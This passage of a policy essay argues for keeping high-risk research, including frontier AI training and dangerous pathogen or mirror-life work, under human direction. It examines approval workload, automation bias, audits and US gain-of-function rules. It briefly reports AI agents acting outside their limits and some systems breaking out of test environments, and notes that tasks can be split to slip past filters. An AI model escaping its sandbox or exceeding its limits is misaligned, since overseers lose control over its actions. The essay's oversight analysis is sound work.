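Companies may be as large an obstacle as the president. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised Amodei's essay but said that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. He argued that the only federal bill it had backed was an industry draft that would override certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, he suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

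### Reserving it while people still do it

Reserving the most consequential AI research for human direction would be easier now than later. Amodei says that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, and METR found that people mostly use them as assistants. A rule that required people to set the goals of training, approve large training runs and control any change to the safety tests would therefore mostly require what companies say they already do. The burden would be small today but much larger once agents could do the same work overnight without waiting for anyone, and by then companies would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

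Such a rule could exempt most daily work. An agent that fixes code or makes an existing model cheaper to run does not need a person to approve each change, as long as it cannot alter how people train or test the next model.

The rule would still require enough people to review the research properly before approving it. If agents produced research 12 times as fast and a company kept the same number of reviewers, each result would get a twelfth of the attention, and approval could become rubber-stamping. To avoid that, the company would have to hire more reviewers or slow research to a pace the existing ones could follow. Slowing it would impose a speed limit even if the law didn't explicitly set one.

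## What about biology and experiments in the physical world?

AI research happens mostly inside computers, where engineers can delete a bad model and train another. Laboratory experiments use up materials, can injure people and sometimes produce things that could escape. If an AI research agent can only write reports, its mistakes hurt nobody until a person acts on them, but if it can also order chemicals and run equipment, they can take effect before anyone reads about them.

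*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an AI agent could cause harm in a chemistry lab. It might send a wrong command to a robotic arm that handles chemicals, or choose reaction conditions that cause an explosion. It might also follow every step correctly and still produce a toxic gas. An experienced chemist would often see the danger, but an agent may not. Researchers publish their findings but seldom record how they work from one step to the next, so developers have little data for teaching agents to work the same way.

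Filtering an agent's instructions and answers doesn't solve this, because the same action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Someone with bad intentions could also split a dangerous project into requests that each look innocent. Tang and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as what it writes.

Most laboratory accidents stay local, but if an organism that can reproduce outside the laboratory escapes, a few cells can become billions, and nobody can collect them again.

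### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

A self-driving laboratory uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one, within a domain that people have defined. King traces the design to Eve, the successor to his robot Adam. Eve screened compounds for early drug discovery. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes a recent example, PoLARIS, which ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial shine brighter. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and PoLARIS varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time. The reactions took place in tiny droplets, so a failed one wasted little material.

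A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that the company connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extracts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and software returned the data to GPT-5 for the next round.

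After six rounds, making a standard test protein cost $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result. The preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates (trays of small wells), but OpenAI's announcement reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

Scientific American reports that Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, calls the laboratory the "Waymo" of biology, after the self-driving taxi company, because researchers set the objective and AI decides how to reach it. But the preprint shows that people also made some of those decisions. They chose the test protein and fixed the layout of the plates, the controls and the permitted volumes. GPT-5 could use only the ingredients on a list. When it suggested more than 20 others, the team asked it to rank them and bought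 the ones that were for sale. When identical samples gave very different results, people reformulated the stock solutions and tested them by hand.

After the third round, the team improved the DNA template and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and a preprint describing the record it was trying to beat. Costs then fell sharply. Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to all these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's own designs. The $422 figure also comes from tests that the team ran by hand in small tubes.

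Before the robots ran each design, software checked only that it was complete and scientifically valid and that the equipment could carry it out. This check alone would pass a dangerous experiment that the robots could perform. The work was safe mainly because people had chosen a harmless protein and a limited list of ingredients.

Newer systems need less human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that *Nature* described in November. A team of AI agents designs and runs DNA experiments from one typed request, using more than 20 types of equipment, while people restock the ingredients and service the machines. In tests, AutoDNA identified a known cancer mutation and stored a quotation in DNA, then recovered it exactly. People still chose those goals, but nobody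 had to approve the steps taken to reach them, which matters little when the goal is as harmless as storing a quotation.

Google has kept more checks in its own experimental system. Zhang (2026) explains in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that software maintains a constantly updated model of the workbench and checks for problems, such as a mismatched container, before it sends commands to the robot. It also saves video and a log of every action. Researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots. In one series of experiments, the system identified what looked like a better molecule, but controls showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. A mistake like that is easy to correct, as long as the experiment that exposes it is safe.

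### Who should approve an experiment?

Tang and colleagues first argued in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) that developers must prioritize controlling risks over making agents more autonomous. Under their proposal, scientists would need training and a licence to use an AI research agent, and supervisors would record every session. Researchers would describe their objectives and the possible risks to a review board, much as they do before a clinical study. A committee of experts might also have to approve each use of a tool that could cause serious harm.

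The version that *Nature Communications* published in September 2025 keeps the licences and the committee, and adds certification for developers. It relies less on researchers to disclose their own risks and more on specialised committees to assess them. But it proposes lighter monitoring, to protect laboratories' privacy and intellectual property. Outside monitors would mostly see anonymised patterns of use, and only critical incidents would need a detailed external review. Kunlun Zhu, one of the lead authors, has since worked on building safer agents, and led the work on *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

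The 2025 version also proposes graduated autonomy, in which an agent begins with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gets more freedom as it meets safety targets. A field could then move from human direction to delegation as evidence accumulates. However, a good record with harmless proteins is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a dangerous virus, and nobody should find out by letting it make mistakes with one. Tang and colleagues also accept that more thorough checks slow research.

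Jimenez and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, under which a person would have to explicitly authorise every physical experiment that an AI system initiates and every irreversible intervention. Each authorisation would be logged to show who had agreed to what, so that someone could be held accountable. They want cloud laboratories and institutional review boards to adopt this rule as a minimum.

But they concede that nobody has worked out how an effective authorisation system would run in a working laboratory. Much of the design depends on what counts as one experiment. The table applies four possible definitions to the GPT-5 project, which took six months.

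| What a person approves | Number of approvals | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| Each mixture | 29,527 | About 160 a day |
| Each plate | 480 | Two or three a day |
| Each round | 6 | One a month |
| The whole project | 1 | Once |

Someone who had to approve 160 mixtures a day would soon be approving them without really checking. If they approved each round instead, they would have time to look for unusual ingredients or a change in purpose, but they would have to trust software to check the individual mixtures. A single approval for the whole project would be enough only if the agent could not go beyond what the person had agreed to.

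Le Cong, who studies AI for biology at Stanford University and co-founded the company LabOS, would divide the work in a similar way. He told the biotechnology magazine GEN that a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He thinks people should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles routine execution. He recommends telling the AI agent that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". He would also have people judge the risk of particular actions, such as editing a human gene.

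This would spare people thousands of pointless approvals, but a written instruction is a weak safeguard. Jimenez and colleagues consider loosely worded instructions inadequate because agents have already acted outside their intended limits. Cong also acknowledges that AI systems sometimes exceed their limits, as several did last summer when they broke out of their test environments. It would be safer to build the limits into the laboratory's software, so that the equipment uses only ingredients and procedures that people have approved. Ginkgo's list of ingredients worked roughly like this.

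Cong is not very worried about an AI system causing physical harm on its own. He argues that it would still need a human accomplice to manufacture and release something like a virus. But an accomplice doesn't have to know what they are helping with. A technician may refill a machine without knowing what it is making, and an agent could split an order among several suppliers, which is one reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Cong himself notes that developers are making progress in connecting AI to laboratories.

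He also compares laboratory AI with self-driving cars, which he says crash 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment. The comparison supports delegating routine work, and machines that repeat a procedure exactly could make experiments easier to reproduce. In a survey that Cong cites, about 70 percent of scientists had failed to reproduce other people's experiments, and half had failed to reproduce their own. But insurers can count car crashes over millions of similar miles, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that handle dangerous microbes. The harm from an accident with those microbes could also spread far beyond the laboratory, while a car crash affects only one stretch of road.

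These proposals work best if more hazardous experiments require more approvals. A laboratory could approve a whole series of droplet experiments at once, but approve work with dangerous pathogens one step at a time. Deciding which pathogen experiments need step-by-step approval is harder, as the long dispute over gain-of-function research shows. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends that laboratories deciding whether to use an agent also ask which tasks they should not automate, even if leaving those tasks to people is somewhat less efficient. It makes sense to ask then, because the laboratory still employs people who can do the work.

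### Mirror life: when human approval is not enough

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has created mirror life, which would be a whole organism made of these opposite forms and able to reproduce.

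In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report with the article. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, and might not recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, but changed their minds after analysing the risks.

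According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, the scientists opposed creating mirror organisms, even with engineered containment safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. They asked funders not to support such projects, but would allow research on individual mirror molecules to continue. HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says absolute biological containment does not exist.

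These critics object to the mirror bacterium itself, whoever directs the research, so they are asking for a prohibited domain rather than a reserved one. If a committee of accountable people decided to create a mirror bacterium, approved every experiment and signed the log each time, the project would meet the standard for a reserved domain but still produce the organism the critics object to.

RAND, a US research organisation, explained in a July 2026 report why the prohibition would have to come early. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises its reasoning. Regulators often adjust their rules as warning signs appear, or respond after something goes wrong. Mirror life may give few reliable warnings, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Graduated autonomy would therefore not help, because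 it depends on learning from experience. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, since a ban that covered only allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

Other institutions have since repeated the warning. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could spread among people or through the environment, with potentially catastrophic results. Scientists and regulators discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore on 28 September. *The Economist* proposed that countries agree to withhold funding for creating mirror organisms, control orders for unusual biochemical components, and restrict AI systems that could help. None of these warnings or proposals binds laboratories.

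The case for prohibition rests on inference, because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might help it evade immune systems but could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The World Health Organization thinks creating a mirror organism is at least about a decade away, and RAND cites experts who expect it to be possible within the next few decades.

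This uncertainty is a reason to wait. A ban would do little harm now, since nobody can yet build the organism and the useful molecules would stay legal. It could also end if the evidence changed, much as biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s after pausing some of it. But researchers would have to gather that evidence without making the organism, and some of the molecules they could study are potential building blocks for it, so a ban would have to specify which work on components is allowed.

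### Does drug regulation make human direction unnecessary?

Drug discovery also involves biology, chemistry and, increasingly, automated laboratories, but a wrong answer usually does much less damage. If an AI system proposes a drug that doesn't work, researchers can find out by testing it on cells or animals. To test a drug on people, a company needs approval from an ethics committee and usually a regulator, and it normally starts with a small group. Most candidates that reach human trials fail. Regulators then examine the results before doctors can prescribe the drug widely.

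More checks follow during manufacturing. Cong lists rules on good manufacturing practice, product-tracking systems, the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for electronic records, periodic inspections and quality control. He expects these to catch variations in production whether or not a company uses AI.

An AI system can choose which compounds to screen and run routine tests on them with little human direction, because people will examine any promising drug thoroughly before patients receive it. Requiring a person to approve every compound would duplicate some of that work and delay treatments, while adding little safety for patients.

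But drug regulation mainly protects the people who take the drug. It doesn't protect a technician from a toxic by-product on the first day of the project, or the neighbours from a microbe that escapes. A tablet reaches patients only if someone manufactures and supplies it, whereas a microbe can spread without anyone applying for a licence. For the same reason, later checks can replace human direction in battery research, but not in fields where the product might get out of the laboratory by itself.

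Regulators also judge only the drugs companies submit, so people still need to choose which diseases to work on, even if an AI system does nearly all the searching.

The checks also depend on human direction. Accountable people decide whether to give a new drug to volunteers, whether to continue a trial and whether the benefits justify the risks. Drug developers can delegate so much of the early work to AI because people still make these later decisions. If AI produced more promising drugs than people could review, companies and regulators might let AI do part of the review, which would weaken the check that justified delegating the search. Regulators would at least need to know where this was happening, and Cong says it is still unclear how companies should record AI's part in experiments and report it to them.

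## Why is the line hard to draw?

If a rule reserves "the most dangerous pathogen work" or "the most consequential AI research" for human direction, a laboratory will find it hard to decide whether its next project counts. Anyone who writes such a rule must first choose whether to reserve a whole field, a stage of research, a type of action, or all work by AI systems with a certain capability.

### One vaccine project, four possible rules

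Suppose a university team wants a flu vaccine that keeps working as the virus mutates. An AI agent reads the literature, predicts which mutations would let the virus escape people's existing antibodies, and designs a protein for the vaccine. Technicians test the mutations in the laboratory. The team then gives the vaccine to animals and, if all goes well, to volunteers. Much of this is routine, and medicine already has rules for the trials. The new dangers are the list of escape mutations, which someone could misuse, and any live virus that carries them.

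| What the rule reserves | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field | People direct all virology | The list and the live virus, along with every harmless step | The same predictions from a machine-learning group that does no virology |
| A stage | People direct laboratory work, and AI may run the design stage | The live virus, along with harmless tests | The list, which the agent produces during design |
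| A type of action | A person approves any experiment that puts new mutations into live virus | The live virus | The list |
| A capability | People direct any AI system that can predict escape mutations | The list, whichever group's system produces it | A live-virus experiment planned with a weaker system or with no AI at all |

Hazards don't follow the boundaries between fields, which universities drew to organise teaching and budgets. Dividing research by stage has a similar problem. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* points out that the line between human and AI work runs within each phase of research, not between phases. In the vaccine project, for example, the design stage produces both a useful protein and a dangerous list.

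A rule about actions fits the hazard more closely, partly because virologists already have safer ways to do some of the same work. *Scanning the horizon* reviews deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many mutated versions of a viral protein and measure what each one does. They can often attach the protein to a harmless carrier particle or display it on yeast, so that nothing in the experiment can cause the disease, as they have with proteins from the Nipah and rabies viruses. Under the action rule, the agent could freely test its mutations on carrier particles and would need approval only for live virus. These safer methods work less well for viruses without an outer envelope, such as polio and its relatives, which researchers have mostly had to study in infectious form. Work on those viruses would therefore need approval far more often.

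Capability is the only one of the four units that covers a powerful system in whatever department uses it, but it also covers the system when someone asks it to format references. Capability is also hard to measure, because a model that can't predict escape mutations by itself may be able to once an engineer connects it to a specialised protein model.

The best available answer is to combine the units in tiers. The type of action would determine whether a project needs approval, while the field and the system's capability would determine how much approval it needs. The vaccine team could let its agent search the literature and design the protein without approval. A named scientist would decide who could see the list of escape mutations and would approve the carrier-particle tests as a single series. Each live-virus experiment would need its own approval from a committee. Somebody still has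 to assign projects to tiers, but a mistake would usually result in too little review rather than none.

### Methods that cross fields

No line around a field stops all progress inside it, because researchers in other fields develop methods that also work there. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. The company had used it on open problems in mathematics, job scheduling in data centres and a circuit for its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, Google's language model, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

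A rule that kept AI research under human direction would have to either cover or exempt agents that do optimisation or chip design. Covering them would also restrict people who schedule trains or design hearing aids, while exempting them would let AI research keep advancing through the exempt fields. Even small gains from these fields would matter because they multiply. If ten exempt fields each made AI training 5 percent more efficient (an invented figure), training would become about 63 percent more efficient. The rule would also have to separate routine AI development from self-improvement, which is difficult too.

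Spillover also occurs within a single field. Virologists sometimes remove an ability from a virus or add one, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the two kinds of work are intertwined. A team that learns which mutation weakens a virus, perhaps to make a vaccine, also learns something about what made it strong. About 24 percent of the publications that CSET identified related to vaccine development, so a rule against harmful work in this field could easily hinder useful work too.

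One response is to leave general methods unrestricted and require approval when someone applies them to reserved work. An agent could improve an airline's scheduling program without permission, but it would need a person's approval to use the same technique to train a new frontier model. This rule would avoid the need to decide whether optimisation belongs to AI research.

Drawing the line at the use of a method for AI self-improvement works only where someone decides to use it that way. A better chip speeds up every AI project that runs on it, without anyone proposing to apply it to self-improvement. Regulators could require approval for training runs above a certain amount of computing power, but as methods improve, developers can build a more dangerous model with the same amount. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would then cover more and more ordinary projects.

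### Defining dangerous pathogen research

The United States has spent over a decade trying to define one narrow category of dangerous research. Gain of function, in its broad sense, means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces public use of the term to 2011, when a dispute broke out over two government-funded projects that had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Some scientists thought such work would help prepare for a pandemic, while others feared it would start one.

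The government has since drawn the line in five different places.

| Rule | Pathogens | Experiments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Those likely to make the virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | No new federal funding during a review |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Those likely to increase either property | Extra review before funding |
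| 2024 policy | Over 100 listed agents, plus any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease | Nine outcomes for the listed agents; for the others, mainly greater spread, virulence or immune evasion | Extra review before funding |
| May 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven outcomes, if they could seriously harm society | Federal funding suspended |
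| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent or toxin | The same seven outcomes | Funding ban, or outside review in less certain cases |

The pause caused confusion almost immediately. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The Congressional Research Service could not determine for certain which projects ultimately stopped.

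A later dispute concerned work that NIH had helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus bind to its host, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into a bat virus called WIV1. The modified virus could infect human cells. Critics argued that the pause should have covered the experiment and that officials should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the researchers hadn't enhanced anything. NIH reportedly agreed that neither rule applied. The two sides accepted the same facts about the experiment but disagreed about what to compare the modified virus with.

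The 2017 framework also excluded viruses that already circulate in nature. *Anatomical Compartmentalization in Chickens Drives Divergent H9N2 Influenza Evolution* reports that review committees decided that rebuilding a bird flu virus in the laboratory was not gain of function, partly because the virus already existed. Critics were more worried about two other gaps. The framework applied only to highly virulent pathogens, but Covid devastated the world because it spread so easily, even though it killed a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that government advisers wanted to extend reviews to pathogens with lower fatality rates. The framework also applied only to federally funded work. When a Boston University team was criticized in 2022 for making a hybrid coronavirus, the university replied that the rules did not cover its study,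 according to *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

The 2024 policy closed the first gap. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the experiments. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

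His order covered far more organisms than the earlier rules, and critics soon said it was too broad. In July 2025, NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

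### The rule that replaced them

The current US rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist vaccines and drugs, letting it infect new hosts, and reviving an extinct pathogen. These outcomes have hardly changed since 2012, when the government first applied them to a list of 15 agents and toxins. Since then, officials have mostly argued about which organisms to cover and how likely an outcome must be.

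The new policy has no list of organisms. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if society could suffer serious harm. Research that could "potentially" lead to such an outcome goes to an independent review body. The policy explains "potentially" as meaning a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts, but it gives no number for either that phrase or "substantial risk". If an experiment has a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, one expert may call that a substantial risk, which would lead to a ban, and another a non-trivial likelihood, which would lead to a review. Reviewers must also weigh the possible medical benefits, so two experts who agree on the danger could still classify the experiment differently.

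*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health emergency agency ASPR, says the policy creates a "single, clear standard". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) finds the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and the penalties high. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Lipsitch told reporters that the policy could be "too permissive" or "too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

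In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reasonably welcomes the review of uncertain cases because no list could anticipate everything that biologists will try. A general standard covers organisms that nobody thought to list, but it leaves scientists less certain than a list would about which other organisms are covered.

The policy leaves a further gap for AI. Purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, does not breach the policy unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, so in effect the government has chosen to regulate a type of action. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will only monitor the use of AI in biology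 for now. An AI agent could therefore produce the vaccine team's list of escape mutations without anyone having to review it. The policy also covers only federally funded work, although a government group will consider rules for private research.

### Can experts recognise dangerous research?

Better definitions would help only if experts could apply them consistently. For *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026), Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues searched the biomedical literature for papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract and found 20,099. Over 73 percent concerned mutations, mostly in human genes, that cause cancer or other diseases, and mentioned no microbe. The team sorted the rest by software and by hand, and judged that 145 looked dangerous under the seven outcomes. Only 86 of those reported experiments, and 47 of these dealt with drug resistance. Of the remaining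 39, just 15 seemed to involve truly dangerous work.

A regulator who searched for the phrase would also miss experiments. The team found 62 papers in which researchers had moved a gene into a different microbe, giving that microbe a new ability linked to disease. Only 12 used the phrase. The other 50 were not necessarily all dangerous, because some of the genes only help a microbe stick to cells, which the team does not count as dangerous by itself.

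Even specialists can disagree about which research is dangerous. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a past collaborator of the team, three biodefense professionals with over 15 years' experience each judged the same 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that 9 were dangerous and 6 were not, and split on the other 7. A university committee is unlikely to do better than these specialists, who disagreed on nearly a third of the papers.

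Godbold and colleagues propose that reviewers ask what each gene does to its host and compare the gene with a catalogue of genes known to cause harm. Some of them have spent two decades building such a catalogue and so have an interest in its adoption, but their proposal would replace an argument about a phrase with a question that experiments can answer. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) similarly recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria, which human experts or AI systems could apply. Agencies could also publish their decisions with reasons, so that scientists planning a borderline experiment could see how reviewers had treated similar ones.

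Objective criteria can settle whether a mutation makes a virus spread faster, but not whether a possible vaccine is worth the risk. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, observes that well-informed people often failed to agree about these experiments because risk and benefit are questions of value. It proposes that scientists first ask whether the research addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat. People would then decide the hardest cases by judgement rather than by definition.

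### How approval becomes a formality

Human judgement is useful only if people have time to exercise it. Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 AI agents running at once. Suppose each agent reached one consequential decision an hour and a person needed five minutes to review it. The decision rate is invented, since nobody has published a real one. The number of reviewers at work at any moment would be

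agents × decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

which comes to 30,000 × 1 × 5 ÷ 60, or 2,500. Agents run through the night and at weekends, so if each reviewer worked 40 hours a week, the company would have to employ about 10,500. If it had only 100 at work at a time, each decision would get 12 seconds. A person can click "approve" in 12 seconds but can't understand a training plan.

The company could keep full review for the riskiest 1 percent of decisions, which would need 25 people at a time. Another 25 could check a random 1 percent of the rest. The July 2026 pathogen policy similarly allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

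Audits are better at detecting repeated mistakes than a single disastrous one. If agents wrongly labelled 100 dangerous decisions as routine, a random audit of 1 percent of routine decisions would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If they mislabelled only one, the chance would be 1 percent. So the software that assigns decisions to tiers matters as much as the reviewers, and people would have to control changes to it. It would be safer to require human approval for every type of action that could cause irreversible harm, whatever risk the agent assigned to it.

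### Deferring to the machine

Even with enough time, reviewers may agree with a machine when they shouldn't, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

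The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82 percent to about 45 percent, so expertise protected them only partly. The sample was small, and reading a mammogram differs from approving an experiment. But the radiologists were doing work they had trained for, on images they could see for themselves, and someone reviewing an agent's research plan may have much less to go on.

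Reliable systems may make the problem worse. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 12 an hour will meet one about every 83 hours, or roughly once in two working weeks. Every other proposal should be approved, so the reviewer gets used to approving. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) raise this difficulty in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, where they ask how people can remain meaningfully engaged with opaque systems, not only whether they remain present.

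Heidari and Mohseni recommend that researchers form their own interpretation before they consult an AI system, because seeing its answer first anchors their judgment. They offer this only as good practice, since nobody can observe whether researchers do so outside supervised settings. In a review office, software could enforce it by hiding the agent's recommendation until the reviewer had recorded a view.

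The company could also plant bad proposals among the real ones, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. If one proposal in every 50 were planted, a reviewer would see a planted one about every four hours, and the company could measure what share of them its reviewers reject. If that share were low, the company would know long before a real disaster that its reviewers were rubber-stamping proposals.

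Planted proposals test only whether reviewers notice known kinds of mistake. Heidari and Mohseni's standard, that an accountable person must be able to defend a decision without AI's help, suggests a harder test. Each month, an examiner could pick a few approvals and ask the person responsible why they agreed and what would have made them refuse. A reviewer who can't describe any proposal they would have refused is not directing the work. The test takes up experts' time, and an articulate person may defend a bad decision well, so it is best suited to the few approvals where a mistake could do lasting damage.

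### Too early to know, too late to change

Even a society that solved all of these problems would have to choose when to draw the line, and would face the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to redirect, but by the time people know what harm it does, companies and workers depend on it, which makes it hard to change.

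Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether hospitals may let AI agents choose their clinical research questions. If it requires human direction in the first year, hospitals lose little, because they still employ people who do this work. But the ministry has no failures to study and may restrict the wrong decisions. If it waits ten years, it will know which decisions go wrong. By then the hospitals may have cut their research staff and signed long contracts, and few young doctors will have learned to design a study.

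American rules on pathogen research mostly followed events. Officials paused funding after the bird flu experiments and a series of laboratory accidents, and the 2024 policy followed Covid. Wolinetz (2024) told the US Senate in written testimony that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and that oversight must therefore be flexible. The July 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years. That interval may suit virology but may be too long for AI, since Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026 alone.

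Collingridge advised against relying on forecasts and preferred decisions whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct. His advice favours narrow rules for AI in research that start while people still do the work and change in response to measurable events. The graduated autonomy that Tang and colleagues propose for laboratory agents would fit this advice, provided that regulators could also tighten approval again, for instance if reviewers began to miss planted proposals. Where a single error would be catastrophic, the restriction would have to come first and stay until evidence from elsewhere justified lifting it.

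Restrictions can become entrenched too. The 2014 pause lasted about three years. When the new pathogen policy appeared in July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements. Work on a treatable disease could therefore lose well over a year to a suspension introduced as temporary. An expiry date would make supporters of a restriction show that it still does some good, but it would also give opponents a date to wait for.

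## What do earlier lines in science and law show?

Scientists and governments have drawn comparable lines before, and some are old enough to evaluate. Biologists limited their own experiments on recombinant DNA in 1975. British law limits how long researchers may grow a human embryo. American law requires inventors to be human, and American agencies may not give certain government work to contractors. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of weapons.

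### Recombinant DNA: strict rules that scientists planned to loosen

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium with genes from a tumour virus could make people ill. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to put off some of these experiments. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

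Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA under conditions. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set the criterion that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they described four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
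|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that releases droplets; no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals, especially primates, in bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
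| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria |

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA wanted to defer a few experiments because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

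The participants relied on weakened bacteria for much of the safety. They learned that they could breed strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and expected these to make experiments many orders of magnitude safer. Even if a careless technician let such a bacterium through an air lock, it would probably die. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test these strains before relying on them.

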